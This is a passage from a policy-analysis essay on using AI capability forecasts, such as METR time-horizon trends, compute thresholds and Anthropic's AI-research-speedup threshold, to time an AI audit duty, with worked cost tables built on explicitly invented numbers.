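The same distinction explains why *AI 2027* has received such different grades. On METR's tests, horizons in 2025 grew at no less than two thirds of the published pace. But Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found a gap at Epoch AI. None of six models, including the two with the highest scores on the organisation's capabilities index, met its standard for employees on its own work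 tasks.

Errors of this kind can also go the other way. The 2025 survey's respondents predicted benchmarks fairly well but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies later earned. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. An analyst who corrects for past errors therefore needs a separate correction for each step from benchmark scores to economic effects. Raising the benchmark trend because it was too slow doesn't justify raising the forecast for unsupervised work by the same amount.

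### How much the record can prove

Most of these forecasts succeeded or failed because progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast. Multiplying the four probabilities in the tournament table shows that the results were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Advances in the same language models produced all four results, so they aren't independent and this ratio overstates the evidence in the experts' favour. If the four results amount to a single event, the ratio is about 3.

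Choosing forecasters by their record since 2024 also favours people who are always bullish. Someone who doubled every trend out of habit would look accurate over this period but do badly in a slowdown. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy in its tournament and beliefs about long-term risks.

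A single miss is weak evidence even against one forecaster. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a prediction from early 2026 that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of being between 15 and 40 hours. A month later METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is at the top of the range. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect one result in five to fall above such a range.

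Better evidence will come from forecasts that cover other periods, especially one in which progress slows. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated in July 2026 that AI would match the best human forecasters in about six months, so graders can check this forecast early in 2027. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

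## Turning a projection into a policy decision

Whether a forecast should change a policy depends partly on how long the policy takes to come into force. The Illinois Act gives developers almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of its main duties. If a legislature adopts a similar duty in December 2026 with the same lead time, the duty binds from June 2028. Assume that the legislature wants audits in place by the time models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person a work-year. METR's three doubling times give three dates for that, and each leads to different advice:

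| Doubling time | Models reach a work-year | A duty that binds in June 2028 is | Last date to adopt it with 18 months' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | November 2027 | 7 months late | May 2026 |
| 130.8 days | September 2028 | 3 months early | March 2027 |
| 196.5 days | January 2030 | 19 months early | July 2028 |

If the fastest trend holds, it is already too late for the legislature to give 18 months' notice, and an adviser should recommend a shorter lead time. At the middle rate, the legislature has only three months of slack and should adopt the duty now. The projected dates are for released models, and Anthropic kept at least one model unreleased for three months or more. A delay that long would use up all the slack for a rule that covers internal use. At the slowest rate, the legislature could spend all of 2027 collecting evidence and still act in time.

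The required success rate matters too. At the middle rate, models would complete work-year tasks 80% of the time by December 2029. A duty meant for unsupervised work would then start 18 months early instead of three months early.

### The costs of acting early and late

A duty that starts too early makes developers pay for audits before there is much to find, and it may target the wrong risk. One that starts too late leaves capable models unaudited. To use invented numbers, suppose each month early costs $10 million, each month late costs $50 million, and an analyst gives the three trends, from fastest to slowest, probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%.

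| Duty binds from | Cost if models arrive in November 2027 | Cost if September 2028 | Cost if January 2030 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 0 | $100 million | $260 million | $102 million |
| June 2028 | $350 million | $30 million | $190 million | $158 million |
| January 2030 | $1,300 million | $800 million | 0 | $790 million |

Starting in November 2027 would cost the least, although the analyst estimates a 70% chance that this is at least ten months too early. Developers would have only 11 months to prepare. If rushing added more than $56 million to their costs, June 2028 would be a better start date.

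Postponing the start by a month saves the cost of an early month if the models have not arrived, and adds the cost of a late month if they have. The duty should therefore start when the chance that they have arrived reaches:

cost of an early month / (cost of an early month + cost of a late month)

With these numbers, that is 10/60, or 17%. It is 50% only when the two errors are equally harmful. Analysts who give ministers only a median date are therefore assuming equal harm, usually without saying so. The formula also treats every month as equally harmful. If the harm from a late rule could be a single catastrophe, the analyst has to estimate the probability of that catastrophe in each month, which is much harder.

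### Scenarios without probabilities

Some official bodies decline to put probabilities on AI's future. For the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four classes of scenario and find the evidence insufficient to rule any of them out:

- **Progress stalls.** In 2030, AI can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support.
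- **Progress slows.** AI can do well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days.
- **Progress continues.** AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take people a month, with only high-level direction.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own.

Their evidence stops in October 2025, and some of these descriptions are quickly becoming outdated. GPT-6 Astra has an 80% horizon of about four hours. From there, even METR's slowest doubling time gives an 80% horizon of a work-month by July 2029, and the middle rate gives August 2028. On this measure, AI could handle the month-long tasks described in "progress continues" well before the end of 2030. However, the scenario covers professional work in general, and at OpenAI the 80% horizon on researchers' own requests was only about 16 minutes in October 2026.

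The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five scenarios, built from six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, loss of jobs, and cooperation between countries. An earlier version, from 2023, had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The Office cut these to 13 by removing implausible ones, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and ask what it would change. Applied to the audit duty, such a test might look like this:

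| Scenario | How a duty on large developers from June 2028 might fare |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn: progress slows, and security measures contain most harms | It costs money for little benefit |
| Open Frontier: progress slows, but many harms are hard to contain | It misses people who adapt open-weight models and run them themselves |
| Augmented Growth: progress continues under international standards | It works, but may duplicate those standards |
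| Transformation Economy: progress continues, and profits go mostly overseas | It depends on enforcement against foreign companies |
| Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | It probably comes too late |

Changing the start date would not close the gap in Open Frontier, so the legislature would need a further measure, such as helping the organisations that attackers might target using open-weight models.

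Scenarios can also guide the choice of date. One approach, which requires no probabilities, is to choose the date whose worst outcome is least bad. In the cost table, the worst outcomes are $260 million for November 2027, $350 million for June 2028 and $1,300 million for January 2030, so the analyst would choose November 2027. But the choice depends on which scenarios are included. If the analyst adds a stall, in which work-year models have still not arrived by January 2035, the worst outcomes become $860 million, $790 million and $1,300 million, and the choice changes to June 2028.

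The OECD paper includes a scenario in which AI capabilities plateau at roughly their 2025 level, while the UK Government Office for Science expects capabilities to keep increasing even in its slow scenarios. An analyst who uses the worst-case method with either set should check whether including a stall changes the result. If it does, it is better to give the stall a rough probability, because the worst-case method counts remote and likely scenarios equally.

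### Compute thresholds

Policymakers can write a rule based on training compute without forecasting dates, because the rule applies to any model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can argue otherwise. California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training runs go from the European threshold to the American one in about 17 months.

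A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, and regulators don't have to agree on what counts as dangerous. But efficiency gains weaken the European threshold as well as the Illinois one. If efficiency triples every year, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in July 2026 will take only 10²⁵ operations by August 2028. This would happen by October 2027 if efficiency grows sixfold a year, or by November 2029 if it doubles.

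New kinds of training can make a threshold out of date sooner. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that this happened to the thresholds in California's SB 1047 before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. OpenAI had introduced o1, its first reasoning model, earlier that month. A year later, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl attributed large gains in mathematics and science to reasoning methods that mostly didn't need larger training runs.

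Lawmakers have partly adapted. California's later law, SB 53, counts compute from reinforcement learning and other further training towards its threshold and requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses when it answers a question. Compute thresholds are therefore reasonable for deciding which developers must run tests, but they are a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

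### A capability threshold in practice

Developers' frameworks often tie safeguards to what a model can do. Capability is closer to the actual concern, but it has to be measured, and Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how much can depend on errors in measuring it. Rodriguez describes the threshold in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal.

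Anthropic's early evidence was thin. Its models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests by February 2026, and according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if Anthropic had picked those 16 at random and all had given the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

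Anthropic's August risk report put its models below the threshold. METR thought that the July models might already have crossed it, but still agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. A model can cross an early-warning threshold and still pose little risk, because the threshold should sit below the level of serious danger. A regulator who took "low risk" to mean "threshold not crossed" would lose the time that the warning is meant to provide.

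On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Anthropic therefore acted on an extrapolation before any released model had clearly met the threshold. Acting early makes sense for safeguards that take months to build, but outsiders can't check the forecast behind the decision.

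METR's estimate of the overall speed-up, 1.9 times with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, lies on both sides of a threshold of 2. Whether such a result should trigger action depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the interval keeps the same proportions as the estimate rises, four possible rules would trigger at very different points:

| The company must act when | Estimate needed |
|---|---|
| The upper end of the interval reaches 2 | 1.4 |
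| The chance of a true value above 2 reaches 17% | 1.7 |
| The estimate itself reaches 2 | 2.0 |
| The lower end of the interval reaches 2 | 2.5 |

The 17% comes from the earlier example, where acting a month late is five times as bad as acting a month early. To find the estimate that matches it, an analyst can treat the upper half of METR's interval as half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 1.9 then means about a 40% chance that the true value is above 2. Someone who considers delay harmful should act at that point, while someone who requires near-certainty should wait until the estimate reaches 2.5.

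The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the statistics. If only AI's contribution counts, METR's best guesses imply a speed-up of about 1.7, which is below 2. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared METR's assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The result also depends on which company is measured. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one.

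Independent testing reduces a company's influence over the result but doesn't eliminate it. METR had inside access to Anthropic only because the company agreed. Mother Jones also reports that Anthropic offered a job to one of the assessment's co-authors during the project, and that the co-author declined. Nothing suggests that the offer affected the findings, but METR has since changed its rules to require staff in this position to withdraw from the work. A law that relies on a capability threshold should give testers a right of access and specify in advance the test, who runs it, who bears the burden of proof, and the deadline for a decision.

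### Rules that call for new evidence

A legislature can also leave the start date open. It could define the audit duty in December 2026, require a review of the evidence every six months, and let a regulator start the duty with six months' notice if a review shows that audits are needed. Developers would know what to prepare for, but would not pay for audits until the duty began.

By June 2027, METR's three trends will have diverged enough for a first review to be informative. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, they predict a 50% horizon of about 520 hours, 150 hours or 65 hours. The nearest two predictions are 1.2 doublings apart, and a single model's horizon is typically about 0.7 doublings from the trend line. Reviewers could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from one model, but probably not from several, provided that testers have enough long tasks.

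If the reviews identify the right trend, the costs from the earlier example fall sharply:

| Trend | Regulator gives notice | Duty starts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | June 2027 | December 2027, 1 month late | $50 million |
| Middle | December 2027 | June 2028, 3 months early | $30 million |
| Slowest | June 2029 | December 2029, 1 month early | $10 million |

With the same probabilities as before, the expected cost is $32 million, compared with $102 million for the best fixed date. Mistakes would reduce this saving. If the reviewers mistook the middle trend for the fastest, the duty would start nine months early, at a cost of $90 million. If they mistook the fastest for the middle, it would start seven months late, at a cost of $350 million. Because the second mistake costs more, the reviewers should give notice when in doubt.

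Annual reviews would be too slow. At METR's middle rate, time horizons grow 2.6-fold in six months and 6.9-fold in a year. Annual publication was also too slow for the International AI Safety Report, whose leaders published an extra update before the second edition was due. In the update, Bengio and colleagues put the best FrontierMath score at about 25%. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, so even the update soon understated what models could do.

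The law should require developers to hand over test results for unreleased models before each scheduled review. It should also specify what happens if they don't, since a developer could otherwise delay the duty by withholding its results. One option is for the duty to start automatically in that case.

### How much evidence to demand

Bengio and colleagues describe the choice between acting early and acting late as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government may entrench measures that don't work if it acts too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if it waits for conclusive data. Their report makes no policy recommendations, but several of its contributors have proposed ways to handle this dilemma elsewhere.

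*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al., 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. The paper points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to delay rules. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, so the public may never see it unless they are required to disclose it. The paper concludes that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment support this conclusion.

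Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, put more weight on the quality of evidence. They want scientific understanding rather than hype to inform policy, and they want policy to speed up the production of evidence. They and Casper's group would agree on many early steps, such as more transparency from developers, but would be more likely to disagree about a costly rule for a risk nobody has yet demonstrated.

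Ball would need high confidence in a forecast before recommending such a rule. He argues that early regulatory choices are hard to undo and that a law fixes the assumptions its drafters made when they wrote it. He opposed SB 1047 because he was unsure when catastrophic risks would arrive and what form they would take. But he also said publicly that he would change his mind if models could reflect on their reasoning and correct their own mistakes. After trying o1, he decided that they could, and a year later he supported SB 53.

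Other forecasters and advisers should copy this practice, because it lets people check whether a sceptic keeps changing their standard of evidence. Its weakness is that it can leave lawmakers too little time to respond. Almost 16 months passed between the release of o1 and the day SB 53 took effect, and at METR's middle rate, time horizons grow about twelvefold over such a period. If lawmakers start drafting only when the warning sign appears, their rule will apply to much more capable models than the ones that showed the sign.

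In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) recommend relying less on forecasts and more on resilience, meaning measures that limit damage and speed up recovery whatever AI turns out to do. They also warn that drastic restrictions designed for superintelligent AI could do harm if AI develops like earlier technologies. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a related case for examining each path to disaster in detail. It predicts that most new risks will resemble old ones and that remedies will be more readily available than either alarmists or their critics suggest. The writers have long studied predictions of environmental catastrophe but claim no special expertise in AI.

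Much of this is good advice for the minister's question about cyberattacks. Fixing known weaknesses faster, testing backups and detecting intruders better would help against human attackers as well as AI. But resilience doesn't remove the need to forecast. Replacing old computers in hospitals takes years, so a government still has to decide how much to spend and which systems to protect first. Resilience also helps less with harms that are hard to recover from, such as a deliberately released pathogen.

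Much of this disagreement is about the two costs in the earlier formula. If a reporting duty costs $1 million for each month it starts too early and $50 million for each month it starts too late, the formula gives a threshold for starting it of a 2% chance that the models have arrived. For a licensing scheme that would drive out small developers and be hard to repeal, an early month might cost twice as much as a late one, which would raise the threshold to 67%. Ball's high standard suits the licensing scheme, while the argument from Casper and colleagues suits the reporting duty. A government can apply both, starting with cheap duties that produce evidence and keeping costly restrictions for when the evidence is stronger.

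### What a policy paper should disclose

Readers of a policy paper can judge an extrapolation only if they can reconstruct it. A small error in the inputs can change the implied trend. The Government Office for Science, for example, reports that the length of tasks that models could complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That implies a doubling time of 3.1 months. But GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, came out in March 2023, and counting from that date gives 4.7 months. The report doesn't name the model behind its 4-minute figure, so a reader can't tell which rate to use.

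A paper should also disclose the judgements that turn its forecast into advice. For the audit duty, the disclosures could fit in one table:

| What to disclose | Entry for the audit duty |
|---|---|
| Measure and starting value | METR's 50% time horizon, Time Horizon 1.1: 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, as corrected in March 2026 |
| Uncertainty in the starting value | 5 to 66 hours |
| Trend | Doubling every 130.8 days, from models released since 2023 |
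| Result with other trends | November 2027 at 88.6 days, January 2030 at 196.5 days |
| Adjustment for real work | None, although agents do much worse on OpenAI's own research tasks than on METR's tests |
| Assumed policy | No pause or agreed slowdown |
| Costs of error | A late month costs five times as much as an early one, so the duty should start at a 17% chance of arrival |
| Source of the evidence | METR, which needs developers' permission to test unreleased models |
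| What would change the advice | A horizon near 520 hours in June 2027 (start sooner) or near 65 hours (start later) |

The analyst should fill in the last row before the new results come out. Otherwise, the analyst can easily explain away a surprising measurement and leave the advice unchanged.
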